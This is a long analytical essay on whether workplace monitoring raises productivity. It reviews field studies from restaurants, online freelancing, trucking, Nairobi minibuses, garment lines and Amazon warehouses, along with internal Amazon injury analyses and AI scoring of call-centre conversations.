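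The improvement came mostly from existing staff changing their behavior. Managers were reluctant to fire anyone, because training replacements is expensive and so many of their staff appeared in the theft reports. Servers with a record of theft did become more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report, which suggests they quit because the job had become less lucrative. The other servers' hours rose by more than 10%.

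Because of those extra hours, sales per server-hour rose by only about $2. A restaurant in the sample had sales of about $44,000 a week, and its 15 to 20 servers worked about 22 hours each, so sales per server-hour were roughly $100 to $130. By this rough calculation, labour productivity rose by about 2%, and much of the rest of the revenue gain probably came from longer hours.

Two other changes could explain some of the gain. The restaurants also began receiving weekly rankings of their servers' productivity, though bartenders, whom the vendor did not rank, improved by similar amounts. Managers also have more time for the kitchen and dining room when they no longer have to look for theft. Pierce and colleagues could not separate this effect from the servers' own effort. If it was large, part of the gain came from better management rather than harder work by the servers.

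### Surveillance without an explanation

Pierce said in a radio interview carried by KCCU (2013) that the level and type of monitoring matter, as does how managers tell employees about it, and that whether monitoring is good or bad is the wrong question. Kala and Lyons later tested whether the way managers tell employees matters, in the experiment that found no average effect of surveillance.

Their workers were freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. A design in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, matches the experiment and describes the job as eight hours of data entry. For the first two hours, software monitored everyone, sending the employer a screenshot and a summary of activity every ten minutes. The researchers then split the workers into a more and a less productive half, based on how many cells they had filled in accurately. Within each half, they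 randomly chose who would stay under surveillance and whether to present this as a consequence of the worker's performance.

Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that, among the less productive workers, those who had to stay under surveillance without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. Among the more productive, those who lost the surveillance without an explanation produced 17% less than those who kept it. Surveillance therefore appeared to reduce output in one half of the workforce and raise it in the other, so an employer who had run the trial on only one half would have drawn a misleading conclusion.

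It is not obvious why a good worker would do less after the screenshots stopped. Clark reports that these workers did not see the change as a reward and said they would rather have more pay. Some may have taken it to mean that nobody cared about the work any longer, but the experiment did not test this.

The average result is weaker evidence against surveillance than it may seem. The registered design called for 780 workers in six groups, but Clark reports 434, or about 72 per group. If individual output had a standard deviation of 30% of the average (an assumed figure), the observed difference between the half under surveillance and the half without it would have to be about 6% or more to be statistically significant. The experiment would then almost certainly have missed a gain like the restaurants' 2% per hour. The job also lasted only as many hours as one working day, so the experiment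 doesn't show how surveillance affects long-term employees. It does give good evidence that the same software can raise or lower output depending on what workers think it is for.

### Opposite responses from strong and weak workers

*Is IT That You Can't Learn, Or You Won't Learn?* uses a difference-in-differences comparison to study the rollout of phone GPS tracking for salespeople at a Chinese wholesale platform for baby products. Sales rose by about 4.75% on average, according to George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they're being monitored?* (2025), with a significant improvement among weak salespeople but a decline among the best.

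The weak workers improved mainly by trying harder, not by becoming more skilled. The best workers also became busier, but this seems to have been a mistake, because they replaced routines that worked with activity that would look good to someone following them on a map.

Aiello and Kolb found the reverse among people doing data entry, perhaps because the jobs differ. The computer counted their entries, so a skilled typist could look good only by doing the job well. A salesperson's skill lies partly in how well she divides her time between tasks and shops, which GPS tracking doesn't capture.

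Chance produces a similar pattern whenever researchers sort people by past performance. Some of last month's top salespeople were lucky and will sell less this month whatever their employer does. Pierce and colleagues had this problem when they split servers by past theft, and they warned against comparing the two groups. A comparison with unmonitored salespeople removes the effect of chance only if researchers sort those salespeople in the same way.

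Research in other settings gives some support to Frey's view that some people work hard without monitoring. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Golvine de Rochambeau on Liberian truck drivers, in which monitoring harmed the performance of those who had been doing well. It also cites a call-centre experiment by Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) that varied how closely the firm checked its workers. Employees with a poor opinion of their employer cheated more when checks became rarer, but those who thought well of it did not.

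An employer could respond by monitoring only the weakest performers, but the Upwork experiment suggests this could backfire. The workers whose output suffered were the less productive ones who stayed under surveillance without being told why.

### More attention from managers

Jensen and colleagues ran an experiment in northern Kenya, where 113 herders photographed grazing land with smartphones and recorded what was growing there. The herders earned between $0.05 and $0.40 per submission, for up to ten submissions a day. Their employer paid only for quantity, which it could easily count, and had no cheap way to judge quality.

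The researchers left one group of herders alone. A second group got a phone call from their manager every five days, with a neutral report on how much data had arrived. A third got the same call, and the manager also told them how much of their data was poor on two measures of quality. Pay and the grounds for dismissal stayed the same for everybody.

Calls about quality improved the quality of submissions, including aspects the manager never mentioned, but did not change their number. Neutral calls had a significantly smaller effect, so contact with a manager can't fully explain the improvement. Jensen and colleagues attribute it to higher job satisfaction and found no sign that the herders had learned to do the job better. Herders who found out that somebody was checking their work became happier with the job, which is nearly the opposite of what Frey feared.

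The app collected the same data from all three groups, which differed only in whether the manager visibly used it. The design also removed the usual reason for the multitasking problem, because herders had to leave an hour between submissions and so had time to take a good photograph without losing pay. Warehouse packers who take more care over each parcel pack fewer, so the result may not carry over to jobs like theirs.

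*Money or Monitoring* (2025) describes a less encouraging case at a Chinese maker of electric cars, where the monitoring was done in person rather than electronically. An independent team made extra visits to a random selection of the 79 workstations in the experiment to watch new recruits at work. Staff already visited each station about 11 times a week, for around five minutes at a time, so the experiment tested the effect of increasing monitoring that was already frequent.

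Team managers gave the closely watched recruits better evaluations, and plant supervisors awarded them more performance bonuses. Both are superiors' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a count of defects. The recruits did not work longer hours and were significantly more likely to quit. Recruiting and training their replacements cost so much that the extra monitoring lost the company money.

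The firm also offered some recruits a signing bonus that raised their pay over three months by about 16%. These recruits worked longer hours and quit less, though their performance did not clearly improve, and the bonus's benefits exceeded its cost. For a firm losing about a quarter of its new workers within ten days, keeping people was worth more than getting slightly better work from them. The experiment did not test how recruits would react to a camera instead of a visitor. But it shows how a firm could lose money on monitoring and still conclude from its performance records that monitoring worked, because the cost of resignations appears in a different budget.

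### Counting with nothing at stake

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that a measurement nobody acts on will change nothing. A garment factory in India provided a test when it fitted radio-frequency scanners to three of its twelve production lines in late 2012. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before working on it, and a running count of their output appeared in real time. The factory was only trying out the technology. It attached no pay or punishment to the counts, supervisors did not use them, and the workers did not believe anything depended on them.

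Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, found that the counts nonetheless raised productivity on simple work and lowered it on complex work. They combined a year of fieldwork in the factory with six years of daily production data. They compared trousers with jackets, which are harder to make, and easier steps with harder ones within the trouser lines.

Ranganathan and Benson attribute the gain to what they call auto-gamification, in which workers turned the count into a private game against their own earlier score. On a simple seam, the count is a fair record of how well the work is going. On a complicated jacket, it leaves out much of what the worker is doing, and they argue that such a score is discouraging. Workers on complex tasks got worse on the measured output itself, so the multitasking problem can't explain their decline.

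Only three lines had scanners, so something else particular to those lines could have affected the result, although the comparison of steps within the trouser lines makes this less likely. The finding suggests that monitoring can work without fear or pay. It also suggests that a firm that puts a counter on every job could lower output in some of them, because the counters reduced output where they measured the work badly, even though the counts had no consequences for workers.

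### Discipline and coordination on the road

Monitoring can raise output through discipline: workers change what they do because somebody may reward or punish it. It can also raise output through coordination, when the firm uses the same records to make better decisions, such as where to send a truck next. Coordination doesn't require anybody to work harder. Suppose a driver covers 500 miles a day, 400 of them with a load. If a dispatcher uses the truck's location to find a closer pick-up, and loaded miles rise to 440 of the same 500, the truck's output rises 10% with no extra driving.

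American trucking firms bought two kinds of on-board computer that help to separate these routes. Simple trip recorders stored data such as speed and idling time for a manager to read after the journey, when it could be used to discipline a driver but not to redirect one. More advanced systems also transmitted the truck's position while it was on the road. In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), the economist Thomas Hubbard estimated that by 1997 advanced computers had raised capacity utilisation, or how fully firms used their trucks, by 13% among the trucks that had them and by about 3% across the industry.

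Hubbard attributed this gain to better decisions about where to send trucks, making it the clearest example of a gain from coordination in this literature. Firms chose which trucks to equip, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. But because the trucks carried more freight, the gain is much closer to what most people mean by productivity than a fall in theft is.

A randomised trial in Nairobi, by contrast, shows discipline with very little coordination. Most minibuses there, known as matatus, run on an informal daily contract, described in *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021). The owner sets a sum that the driver must hand over at the end of the day, and the driver keeps the rest. The owner also pays for repairs, so a driver who swerves off the road to get round a traffic jam collects more fares without paying for the damage.

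The researchers put tracking devices in 255 minibuses and gave half of the owners, chosen at random, an app that showed the vehicle's location, the hours and distance driven, and safety violations. Drivers in both groups knew their vehicle was tracked, so the experiment measures the effect of letting owners see the data, separate from any effect of drivers knowing they are recorded. Each owner had only one minibus, so there was no fleet to coordinate.

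UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) reports that owners with the app lowered the daily target by about 5%, which reduced the pressure to take risks. By the fourth month, repair costs had fallen by roughly 45% and the owners' profit had risen by almost 14%. Drivers spent about 10% more hours on the road to collect about the same revenue as before. The published paper, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), also reports suggestive evidence that some owners expanded.

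Revenue per driver-hour must therefore have fallen by about 9%. By the usual measure of labour productivity, the drivers became less productive, while the business became more profitable because its vehicles were damaged less. The savings on repairs are a real economic gain. The drivers' extra hours count against that gain, but the owner doesn't pay for them because drivers on this contract aren't paid by the hour.

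In the 2021 version of the paper, Kelley and colleagues estimated that monitoring made the working relationship worth about $41 more to the owner and $31 less to the driver. On those figures, about three-quarters of the owner's gain was a transfer from the driver, and their combined gain was only about $10.

Yet 98% of the drivers said at the end that they preferred working with the device. The economist David Schönholzer, who co-wrote the study, attributes this to trust, because careful drivers could now convince owners who had been too suspicious to believe them. The $31 estimate is based mainly on the burden of longer hours and safer driving, so it may well miss something that drivers valued. Drivers may also have given that answer to be polite to the researchers. Even so, the experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that workers always feel insulted by tracking.

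Owners seem to have used the data mainly to protect their own money. The 2019 version, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*, reports that the tracking data alone did not make driving safer and that only an added cash incentive did. This fits with the lower repair bills if drivers stopped doing things that damage a minibus, such as driving off the road, but kept doing things that endanger passengers.

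Since December 2017, US federal rules have required most long-distance truckers to record their driving hours on an electronic device connected to the engine, in place of paper logs that were easy to falsify. The purpose was to reduce fatigue by enforcing limits on hours, not to raise output. In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that small carriers broke the limits less often after the rule took effect. But their crashes did not fall, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding. Many truckers are paid by the mile, so a driver who can no longer exceed the limits has a reason to drive faster, and the rule may have made driving less safe.

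Software that a firm buys to coordinate work usually also gives it the means to discipline workers. Houeix (2026) distinguishes technologies that firms introduce to monitor workers from digital tools that make workers observable incidentally, and points out that somebody has to decide who sees the data, in how much detail and when. A delivery company could show its dispatcher where every van is now without giving supervisors a permanent record of every stop. If most of the gain comes from dispatch, as Hubbard's estimates suggest for trucks, the company would lose little by not giving supervisors that record.

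### What separates the gains from the nulls

The gains tend to appear where monitoring exposed something costly that the employer could not otherwise see. Restaurant managers knew that servers stole but not which ones, and minibus owners paid for damage without knowing how it happened. In the Upwork experiment, the employer could already count every accurate cell, so it learned almost nothing more about the work from screenshots. Holmström's informativeness principle predicts little effect here. The principle also applies to how much oversight already exists. *Money or Monitoring* suggests that the returns to additional monitoring probably depend on how much a firm already does, and the car plant did a lot.

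Whether somebody visibly uses the data also seems to matter. All 255 minibuses had trackers and the same app recorded every herder's photographs, but behaviour improved where an owner or manager looked at the records and acted or spoke based on them. The garment factory is the exception, since workers there responded to numbers that nobody used. However, their counts were displayed in front of them all day, unlike the minibus drivers' and herders' records.

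The third difference is how much of the job the measure covers. Running counts helped on simple seams and hurt on jackets, and GPS tracking disrupted the salespeople whose success depended most on judgement. But narrow measures don't always backfire. Pierce and colleagues cite research by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2012) in India, where cameras recorded teachers' attendance and attendance affected their pay. The teachers did not neglect other parts of the job in response. The main problem had been absence, and a teacher who is already in the classroom has little to gain by not teaching.

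These conditions fit the studies partly because they come from those same studies. There are fewer than ten cases, in jobs as different as herding and car assembly, and nobody chose the sites for comparison. A better test would install one system in randomly chosen branches of a single firm, after measuring how much each branch was losing to whatever the system detects. If the explanation is right, the branches with the largest hidden losses should gain most, and those that already had good records should gain almost nothing.

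## Enforced work rates in warehouses

Warehouse managers already know from scanners how many items each worker handled. A quota adds a penalty for falling short, whereas theft-detection software in a restaurant gives the manager new information. Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented case of enforced quotas, though the documents contain far more about injuries than about output.

Most of those documents appear in the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff conducted 135 interviews and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers and 285 documents from Amazon. Sanders opened the inquiry to find out why so many Amazon workers get hurt, and people who volunteer for such an inquiry have probably had worse experiences than most.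 The internal Amazon studies that the staff obtained are better evidence than the volunteers' accounts, although the staff chose what to quote.

### How Amazon's system works

After a worker scans her badge at a workstation, every item she scans goes on her record. The software divides the number of items by the hours worked to get her units per hour, which Amazon calls her "rate". Workers told the committee that they had to stow as many as 350 items an hour, pick as many as 450, or seal 600 small packages on a machine. Targets differ between sites and tasks.

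The software also measures the seconds between scans, which Amazon calls takt time. One screen that supervisors used to check stowers showed an expected rate of 250 items an hour and an expected takt time of 12 seconds. At that pace, 250 items take 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes an hour for everything else. A worker elsewhere had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time lost to stretching, toilet trips and machine faults.

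A third measure, "unknown idle time", adds up longer gaps in which a worker is inactive without a reason that Amazon accepts. Once the total passes an hour in a shift, Amazon also logs "time off task". In one case from Amazon's records, a worker with 48 minutes of idle time explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

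Managers then compare workers with each other. One packer received an on-screen message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. At several sites, junior managers had to visit and coach the slowest workers every shift.

Each week, Amazon compares a worker's speed with that of others doing the same job at the same site. The slowest 5% may receive a write-up, a formal disciplinary notice, and repeated write-ups lead to dismissal. The company told the committee that such dismissals are rare and that the process covers only a minority of fulfilment-centre workers, all of whom are in entry-level jobs and have at least 160 hours' experience.

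Amazon denies having fixed quotas, a distinction that matters because some American states now regulate warehouse quotas. In its reply to the committee, Amazon says it bases expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week. This is accurate but incomplete, because workers still have a target, even if it moves with the team's speed. If 60 people do the same job, three of them are in the slowest 5% however fast all 60 work.

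Holmström's informativeness principle provides a reasonable defence of ranking workers against each other. If a conveyor stops and everybody slows down, ranking doesn't penalise anyone for the stoppage, whereas a fixed quota would. But under ranking, one worker's extra speed puts another at risk of discipline, so they may all work faster without being any safer from it.

In 2020, Amazon issued automatic write-ups only to workers who were in the slowest 5% and also at or below about half their expected rate. A worker doing 200 an hour against a target of 300 would not have received one. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. If it does, few workers face formal discipline, and most of the pressure comes from coaching, rankings and the fear of being written up.

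### What the rate misses

Amazon disciplines workers for errors as well as slowness, which reduces one form of the multitasking problem because pickers can't protect their jobs simply by trading accuracy for speed. Safe movement is harder to record. Amazon shows workers videos about bending at the knees and stepping forward with a box, but one worker told the committee that nobody who worked that way could meet the required rate. If that is typical, workers under pressure to work fast put less effort into protecting their backs.

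Workers can also raise their rate without moving more goods. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 workers, each from a different Amazon warehouse, and followed three online communities where workers discuss the job. One stower with ten copies of the same book would scan a single copy and the shelf ten times, then shelve all ten at once. A picker printed the barcodes for shelves and items so she could scan them from one spot instead of walking to each location.

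These tricks may save some time, but they risk errors in the stock records. Another trick only moves work to someone else. When the software gave a picker a route with items spread far apart, he could log out for five minutes until it passed the route to a colleague, then log back in and hope for a better one. This raised his measured rate, presumably lowered his colleague's, and lost the warehouse five minutes of picking.

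Managers can distort the figures too. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that some managers edited the records to hide hours, which makes output per hour look better. Jobs such as restocking workstations or clearing empty containers often produce no automatic record. The sample was sixteen people, most in their twenties and all recruited online, so it can't establish how common these problems are. Still, they make a rise in individual rates weak evidence of higher productivity. A better measure would be the whole building's output of correct parcels per paid hour.

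### The pause in 2020

Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and suspended write-ups for working too slowly about two weeks later. It also gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until the start of May. Injury rates fell to 40% below their 2019 level, and an internal team called Project Soteria investigated why.

The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight workers lifted, and their past injuries and write-ups. Injury rates were most strongly correlated with the number of orders at a site, the work rate and the total weight lifted. Idle time rose during the pause, and the team suggested that the extra idle time broke up long stretches of fast work.

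The team also concluded that suspending speed discipline had helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed write-up and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team suspected stress and fear of dismissal were the cause.

The doubling has another plausible explanation. A worker whose shoulder is starting to hurt slows down, gets written up for it, and then reports the injury. The write-up would precede the report without causing the injury. Soteria also found that a previous injury made another more likely, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss.

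A more obvious problem with the 40% fall is that the pandemic changed what customers ordered, which employees came to work, how close together they stood and perhaps how willing they were to report a sore back. Amazon changed its policy across its whole network at about the same time, so no warehouses kept the old policy to serve as a comparison. The 42 variables can correct for some of the pandemic's effects, but only those that Amazon recorded.

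During the pause, managers could not issue write-ups for speed, but they issued more for behaviour, attendance and safety. Any change in productivity could therefore reflect this shift in discipline, the extra leave or the pandemic. Amazon ended the unlimited leave in May but did not resume speed discipline until October, so a careful analysis could in principle separate the effects of those two changes.

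Soteria recommended that Amazon continue its suspension of discipline for slow work while the team did more research, and that it give workers more time off. Senior leaders rejected both recommendations. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or increasing late deliveries. Amazon later reduced the share of workers who could be written up for slow work from 5% to 3%, then raised it back to 5%.

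The rejection is good evidence that Amazon's leaders believed enforcement raised output. It supports the premise that firms adopt monitoring to raise productivity, but the leaders' belief doesn't establish how large the gain was.

### What a faster pick rate would have required

After the leaders' request, the Soteria team instead looked for the highest rate it could set without increasing the likelihood of injury, assuming Amazon could adjust policies such as leave, staffing and discipline. For pickers in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to the worker, that rate was 341 items an hour, 21% higher than the 282 required at the time.

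It came with seven other changes. Three of them show how expensive the plan would have been:

- Amazon would have had to staff its sites at 100% of the planned headcount, a 26% increase on its usual level.
- Unpaid time off would have had to rise by more than 600%.
- Managers would have had to issue far more write-ups.

If the headcount figure means 26% more people at work, and each picks 21% faster, they would pick about 52% more items. A site without that many extra orders would have to leave people idle or send them home, which may explain the extra time off. Amazon pays no wages for unpaid leave, but it has to recruit and train more people to cover the same hours.

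"No increase in injuries" means that the team held the likelihood of injury per worker constant. With 26% more workers, total injuries would have risen by roughly 26%. Injuries per item picked would have fallen by about 17% under the same plan, because each worker would have handled more items.

The plan's call for more write-ups is surprising because the same team had linked write-ups to injuries. Presumably the team assumed in its model that write-ups would raise speed and that the extra rest and staff would offset the harm. That would require an estimate of how much a write-up raises speed, but the Senate HELP Committee doesn't report one. It also isn't clear whether 282 and 341 were speeds that workers reached or targets that Amazon set for them. Amazon's ergonomists did not take part in the project. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

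### Whether speed causes the injuries

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the analysis. In 2022, after Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot delivered a new set of shelves, the company had a second internal team, Core AI, review Soteria's data. Contrary to Soteria, Core AI found that faster workers had lower injury rates. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and frailer, and recommended against testing the pause.

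Core AI's result doesn't show that speeding up is safe. Suppose one picker handles 300 items an hour and has a 4% chance of injury in a year, while another handles 200 and has a 6% chance (these figures are invented). The faster picker is safer, but if a manager pushes the slower one to 240 items an hour and her risk rises to 7%, working faster has made her less safe. The safety of enforced rates depends on how the same person's risk changes with speed, and Core AI's data couldn't be used to follow individuals over time.

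Core AI acknowledged that some workers in its data may have been slow because they were already hurt. It also had no data on workers' targets, so it could not rule out that high targets made them rush. A third internal analysis, also from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses but little or none at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness later criticised this analysis for leaving out factors such as how long workers had been in the job.

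Amazon could have settled much of this by adding the pause at randomly chosen robotic workstations and comparing injuries and output there with those at the other workstations. It had a proposal to test the pause but decided not to go ahead.

The first of Amazon's two further arguments is a legal case in Washington State, where the safety regulator had cited the company for hazardous work. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that Amazon's pace was hazardous. Amazon won again on appeal, and the state said it planned to appeal further. The ruling is a serious setback for the claim that the pace is dangerous, but it does not prove that the pace is safe.

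Amazon's second argument is that its rate of recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, whereas injuries should have risen if speed caused them. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers and removing steps from the journey, which would shorten delivery times even if pickers worked at the same pace. Delivery times therefore can't show whether faster picking is safe.

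If Amazon is right, its biggest productivity improvements came from coordination, as they did in the trucks Hubbard studied, and not from what it calls "pushing people harder". That makes it less clear what the write-ups contribute.

### A limit on picks and a change of task

Around 2021, another internal team, Project Elderwand, tried to find out how many items a picker in a robotic warehouse can handle before the risk to her lower back becomes excessive. Its upper limit was 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker was doing 2,398 a shift, and at some sites pickers could exceed 3,000. Soteria's rate of 341 an hour would have come to about 3,070 a shift.

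The Senate HELP Committee reports that the limit would have cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints and tendons, by 19.1%. That figure may be the reduction in picks rather than in injury risk, because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%. Elderwand also estimated that every 100 extra items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%, which implies that 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3 or 4%.

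Giving up 19% of a picker's output might be worth it if that prevented 19% of these injuries, depending on what an injury costs, but it is much harder to defend if it prevented only 4%. More rest or a better workstation might then prevent as many injuries at lower cost.

Elderwand proposed software that would make pickers take breaks if they were on course to exceed the limit. Amazon ran a trial that the team had designed to look for disruption to operations and knew was too small to measure injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. But a company witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, so the trial did not test the limit itself.

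A test of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington between April and June 2021 had more encouraging results. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different task, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. The average pick rate first dropped from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

The test covered only three months at one warehouse, so chance could explain much of the fall in injuries. Work rates may also have risen for unrelated reasons, such as pickers gaining experience. Still, a manager who looked only at the first few weeks would have recorded a 13% loss and cancelled the programme. Amazon says it has since introduced some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

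### How much output enforcement adds

None of the internal studies that the Senate HELP Committee describes measured how much output Amazon gained by enforcing its rates. They contain pick rates, injury rates and counts of write-ups, but they do not compare output with and without the threat of discipline, even though Amazon had suspended that threat for about half a year while its scanners kept recording.

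The rise in idle time suggests that workers did less while the pause lasted, but idle time doesn't measure output. A picker who rests for five more minutes an hour loses 8% of her working time, but she may make up for some of that by working faster or making fewer mistakes. Only items per paid hour could show the net effect, and the pandemic would complicate even that comparison.

The closest thing to a productivity estimate concerns optional computer games, available at many workstations, in which workers advance by completing tasks faster. According to an internal tool for supervisors, workers who played became 20% more productive over time than those who didn't. Keen workers are probably more likely to play, so the games may not explain the whole difference. Some gain is plausible, since the garment workers in *A Numbers Game* sped up on simple tasks when they could see a running count.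 But even if the games raise productivity, that doesn't show that discipline does. Amazon denies that it intends the games to make people work faster.

Amazon's records would allow a much better test. Workers just inside the slowest 5% are almost identical to those just outside it, apart from the risk of a write-up. If enforcement works, those just inside should speed up more over the following weeks. The comparison also accounts for people's tendency to recover from an unusually bad week on their own, since both groups should do so about equally. It would miss the threat's effect on everyone else, which could be larger, so the company would also need to vary the threshold between sites.

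### Paying for speed

*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) estimates the effect of tying a bonus, rather than a penalty, to scan data at another warehouse. The workers collected products for online orders, and the company could see every scan, minute by minute. It first paid everyone a fixed hourly wage, then kept that base wage and added a weekly bonus for beating target speeds. Output per hour rose by about 12.5%, in a difference-in-differences comparison with a second warehouse where pay arrangements had not changed.

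The company was already collecting the measurements, so the gain came from using them, as Holmström's argument predicts. It also came without much threat, since the company's policy was not to dismiss people for being slow. It intervened only once a worker fell 30% below average, and then it gave her more training.

The bonus averaged about 10% of weekly pay. If pay rose by 10% and output by 12.5%, the labour cost of each item fell by only about 2%. Most of the gain went to the workers, who also did the extra work. The company would save a little more on hourly costs such as heating and lighting. The output estimate counts scans, so it does not account for any change in errors or injuries.

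If a firm raises a bonus target whenever workers beat it, workers have a reason to slow down to keep later targets low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Amazon's expected work rates could create the same problem, because they depend on what the team achieves.

Abeler and colleagues tested whether workers slow down to avoid higher targets later, using 1,294 new workers. In weeks 4 to 6, all of them had the same fixed targets. Half knew that their own speed in those weeks would count for half of their target in weeks 7 to 9. A worker who fully understood this should have slowed down by at least 5.5%, according to a model fitted to the workers' response to the original bonus. The actual reduction was 0.1%, with an interval from a 1.2% fall to a 1.0% rise.

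In a second trial, lasting ten months, the average speed of one randomly chosen group set the next month's targets for everyone. That group slowed down by about 1.0%. Even after months of experience, most of its members were apparently still not slowing down on purpose to get easier targets.

The researchers think workers didn't realize that working faster early on could reduce their later pay. They ran a short online version in which workers from the same warehouse clicked a button for money. When asked to describe the best strategy, 19% mentioned the effect on later pay under rules resembling those in the warehouse, compared with 44% under rules that simply subtracted early earnings from later ones. People also held back more under the subtraction rules.

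This helps a firm that wants to keep its targets up to date, but part of the benefit depends on workers misunderstanding their own pay. The researchers estimated that under the existing scheme, a worker lost the equivalent of at least 6% of the average weekly bonus by working harder than was in her interest. They also calculated that some workers could be worse off if everyone understood the scheme, because the firm might respond by setting targets so high that nobody earned a bonus.

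The warehouse that paid bonuses and the one that issues write-ups differ in too many other ways to be compared directly. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon offered no bonus or promotion for exceeding the rate. Nobody has tested the two approaches by offering bonuses to some workers in a warehouse and threatening others with discipline, then comparing their output, injuries and resignations. A higher hourly wage would also be worth testing in such an experiment.

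### When an algorithm hands out the work

One of the largest reported gains from algorithmic management in a warehouse involved no extra monitoring. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues at a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Fifty hourly-paid pickers worked through lists of about 20 items. Half received each list from a manager, while the other half scanned a barcode to get it from a device.

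An algorithm had drawn up the lists for both groups, and the lists were equally difficult, so the groups differed only in where they thought the work came from. Pickers who thought it came from an algorithm were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload. They also rated the process as fairer, and the gain was largest among people who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment like this one produced similar results.

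The 17.9% can't be an effect of surveillance, because the researchers tracked speed the same way in both groups. It isn't an effect of better software decisions either, since the same software made the decisions for everyone. The figure is therefore not evidence for quota systems.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm raised productivity by encouraging pickers, or whether a manager lowered it by annoying them when handing out work in person. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so neither arrangement was the normal one. If the manager caused the difference, a warehouse that already uses a pile of paper would gain little from the software. The result comes from 50 people over two weeks, and the effect may shrink as the arrangement becomes familiar.

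The experiment does fit one complaint about Amazon. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that being on good terms with a manager helped, because managers decide whether to believe an explanation for idle time. If pickers value an algorithm for its impartiality, an automatic count could easily lose that advantage when managers choose whom to excuse.

### How much detail Amazon needs

The French case over Amazon's scanners raised the narrower question of whether the company needed so much information about individuals. The regulator, CNIL, accepted that business demands could justify a scanner system. But it argued that supervisors could spot someone in difficulty from live data, and that weekly totals for each worker were enough to plan shifts, assess performance and identify training needs. On that view, a month of detailed records gave managers very little more that they could use, while greatly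 increasing the intrusion on workers.

The appeal court agreed about the records but not about the indicators. PPC Land reports that the court found that the "Stow Machine Gun" flag did not impose a speed requirement, and that ten minutes was long enough to make the idle-time flag proportionate. But the court also found that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for a month, even for purposes such as coaching and evaluation.

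Amazon had a strong financial reason to explain what a month of individual records was for, but its explanation did not persuade the judges. The court was applying privacy law, not measuring productivity, so this doesn't prove that the stored data had no effect on output.

Before the appeal, Amazon offered to drop the "Stow Machine Gun" indicator and raise the threshold for idle time from 10 minutes to 30. If close tracking of short pauses raises output, warehouses with the 30-minute threshold should pack fewer correct parcels per paid hour than those with the 10-minute threshold. Amazon has warehouses in many countries and could test this by introducing the change at a few of them at a time, which would provide the comparison that the sudden pause in 2020 did not.

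## AI scoring and feedback in call centres

Call-centre software has long recorded how many calls an agent takes and how long each one lasts. AI performance scoring also rates what the agent said. In several studies, firms improved results by roughly 7 to 15% when they used recorded conversations to coach agents or help them during conversations. None of those studies tested a score that decides an agent's pay or job, so they provide little evidence about scoring as a disciplinary tool.

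### How software scores a call

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical system at a debt-collection call centre in Asia, which belonged to a large lender given the pseudonym Omega Corp. Speech recognition turned each recording into text. The software then converted the text into numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings had similar numbers, and measured how far the agent's words were from the best scripts in a company library. It marked the agent's mistakes, such as a vague statement or an insult, and attached a better line from the library to each one.

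Software can also sort calls instead of comparing them with a script. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial firm where a model labelled every call with its topic, the customer's time on hold and features of the agent's speech, including filler words such as "um" and hedges such as "I think". The firm had chosen all the labels beforehand. In both systems, people decided what a good call sounds like before the model graded anything. If they chose a poor standard, the model could still apply it consistently.

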